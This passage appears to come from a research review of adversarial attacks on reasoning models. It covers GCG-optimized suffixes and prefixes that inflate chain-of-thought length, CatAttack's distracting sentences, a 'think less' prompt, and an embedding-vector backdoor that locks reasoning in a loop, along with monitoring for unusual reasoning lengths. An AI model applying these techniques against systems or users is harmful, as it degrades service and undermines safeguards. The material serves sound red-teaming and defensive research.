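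The transfer test had no random-suffix control, which matters most for R1 and QwQ. Random tokens lengthened the distilled Qwen's reasoning on ORCA by 40%, while the suffixes from Qwen lengthened R1's by 21% and QwQ's by 30%. Some or all of those two increases could come from appending any gibberish. The increases on OpenAI's models, between 81% and 189%, are harder to explain that way.

None of Huang and colleagues' plain GCG suffixes got a harmful answer from o3-mini, but suffixes from small open models more than doubled the length of its reasoning. So a gibberish suffix can evidently affect this model without breaking its refusals.

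### A stronger attack and a weaker rerun

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, aimed GCG at a short target instead of a long one. They optimized a prefix, placed before the problem, to make the model open its reasoning with a brief phrase of doubt. Kim and colleagues also targeted the opening of the reasoning when they attacked TARS, but that opening had to lead to a harmful answer. In *Chatter Attack* the opening only has to lead to more text, and a phrase of doubt is a natural way for a reasoning model to begin.

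With an optimized suffix, average output length on GSM8K rose from 424 tokens to 13,346 for the distilled Qwen-7B, from 991 to 3,298 for QwQ-32B, and from 253 to 1,980 for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy fell from 98–100% to 70–76%. Miao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the many outputs that reached the length limit before giving a valid answer.

They also looked at why some attempts failed when the loss targeted only the opening phrase. Tokens late in the reasoning attended less to that phrase in failed attempts than in successful ones. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that an early phrase can influence text thousands of tokens later if the model keeps attending to it. Miao and colleagues added one loss term that rewards such attention and another that keeps the model uncertain about its next token.

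Their paper also contains a rerun of the method of Si and colleagues, with much weaker results:

| Model | Output, no attack | Output, rerun of Si and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 424 | 546 |
| QwQ-32B | 991 | 2,748 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 253 | 420 |

On the distilled Qwen, the method lengthened the output by 29% in the rerun, but to about 3.5 times its normal length in Si and colleagues' own test. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the rerun produced no increase for QwQ or gpt-oss-20b. Researchers who rerun a competing method may not get its best results, and the setups clearly differed, since the unattacked distilled Qwen scored 99% on GSM8K in one paper and 82% in the other. Both papers found that optimized tokens lengthen reasoning on GSM8K, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

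### Ordinary sentences: CatAttack

Irrelevant text can disturb a reasoning model even when it is readable. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended ordinary sentences to maths problems. In their method, CatAttack, one language model proposes an addition to a problem, a second tries to solve the altered problem, and a third checks the answer. The solver was DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length and so takes less time and money to attack than R1.

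Of 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, the search found a misleading version of 574, and 114 of those also misled R1. The researchers checked the successful prompts by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original problem. They ended up with three additions that can follow any problem: advice about saving money, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a particular wrong answer.

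On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and that of a distilled Qwen-32B rose from about 2.8% to 8%. But the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences led to an error. If 1.5% is the chance of an error on a single run, three independent runs with no added sentence would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. Much of the reported tripling could therefore come from the extra tries. Individually, the suggested wrong answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the remark about cats left it unchanged.

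The sentences also lengthened some replies. R1's reply more than doubled in length in 16% of cases, and o1's in 10%, though Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often two runs on the same unaltered problem differ that much. Si and colleagues tested the remark about cats on GSM8K with greedy decoding. It lengthened the distilled Llama's reasoning from 574 tokens to 668 and the distilled Qwen's from 169 to 237, a much smaller increase than the optimized suffixes caused.

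### Longer reasoning is not always more careful

In one of Rajeev and colleagues' examples, R1 solved a geometry problem about a triangle in 2,346 tokens and gave the correct length, 61. When the problem was followed by the question suggesting an answer of around 175, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, seven times as many, but ran into contradictions. It failed to finish the calculation and used the suggestion to settle on 175.

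The token suffixes support the same point less dramatically. On ORCA, the distilled Qwen wrote nearly four times as much reasoning with an optimized suffix and got one more problem right out of 50. In the *Chatter Attack* experiments, the models wrote far more and answered far fewer problems correctly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern without an attacker, where accuracy rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer.

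Si and colleagues argue that their suffixes produce more reasoning, not just more words. They found that the average number of sentences rose from 31 to 88 for the distilled Llama and from 7 to 74 for the distilled Qwen, and that more sentences opened with words like "Wait". But a sentence count doesn't distinguish new ideas from repeated ones, and their loss directly rewarded those opening words.

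Anyone who uses the length of the reasoning as a sign of safety still has to read it to find out whether the model was working on the question, because a count of reasoning tokens only measures how much computation the model used.

### Attacks that shorten reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues' "think less" prompt, which strengthened their many-shot attacks, shortens reasoning instead of lengthening it. Human testers found the prompt, and it cut o1-mini's reasoning much more than o1-preview's. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a defender can detect this attack by monitoring for unusually short reasoning. The monitor would also need an upper limit to catch attacks that lengthen reasoning.

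They also checked whether their other attacks worked by shortening the reasoning. In most cases the amount of reasoning barely changed, and with size-limited soft tokens it sometimes grew. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that an attacker can't easily cancel the benefit of a high reasoning setting.

The "think less" prompt is not an optimized token string. Li and colleagues' triggers hidden in code were closer to one, but they made a model stop thinking early only in the easiest and least realistic version of the experiment.

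### A vector that keeps a model in a loop

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tried to stop a model's reasoning from ever ending. They optimized a single embedding vector, much like the soft tokens in the OpenAI experiments, so that the model tends to follow each sentence with a word of hesitation. In tests on four reasoning models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, every run on all three sets of maths problems reached the limit of 4,000 tokens. Without the vector, the models averaged between 525 and 955 tokens on GSM8K.

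An attacker who can only type text can't enter an arbitrary vector. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their vector with the nearest real token, the effect disappeared, even after they had trained the vector to tolerate noise. In the end, they replaced an existing token's embedding in the model's weights with the vector. This makes the attack a backdoor, which works only if the victim installs the altered copy of the model.

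Their failure shows how much power an attack can lose when it has to use real tokens. But it doesn't rule out a loop caused by real tokens, because they converted a finished vector into real tokens, whereas GCG searches among real tokens from the start. Li and colleagues got endless repetition from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a trigger made of real tokens.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Token suffix? |
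|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Ten tokens after the problem, found with GCG | Yes |
| Miao and colleagues | Tokens before the problem, found with GCG | A token string, but a prefix |
| "Think less" | A prompt found by human testers | No |
| CatAttack | Ordinary sentences written by a language model | No, although they follow the problem |
| Zhang and colleagues | One embedding vector, planted in the weights | No |

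### Why this is not evidence about refusals

Si and colleagues used maths problems, so the models had nothing to refuse. A suffix that lengthens reasoning only strengthens a tendency that reasoning models already have, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome safety training. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a study of monitors for reasoning text, makes a similar distinction, describing such attacks as increasing computation rather than controlling the final answer.

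Partial success also counts for much more when an attacker wants long outputs, because every extra token is a gain. A jailbreak that lengthens the reasoning but still ends in a refusal has failed. In Si and colleagues' experiments, the models mostly still reached correct answers, so the suffixes changed the length of the reasoning much more than its conclusion, which a jailbreak would have to change.

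The *Chatter Attack* results suggest that GCG can control how the reasoning begins when the request is harmless. They don't show how often a harmful answer would follow such control.

None of these studies added a lengthening suffix to a harmful request, and earlier findings suggest opposite effects. Longer thinking made many attacks on o1 less successful, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* found that the refusal signal can weaken as reasoning gets longer. Reasoning that a suffix has filled with hesitation may also differ from what a model writes at a higher effort setting, so neither finding is certain to apply.
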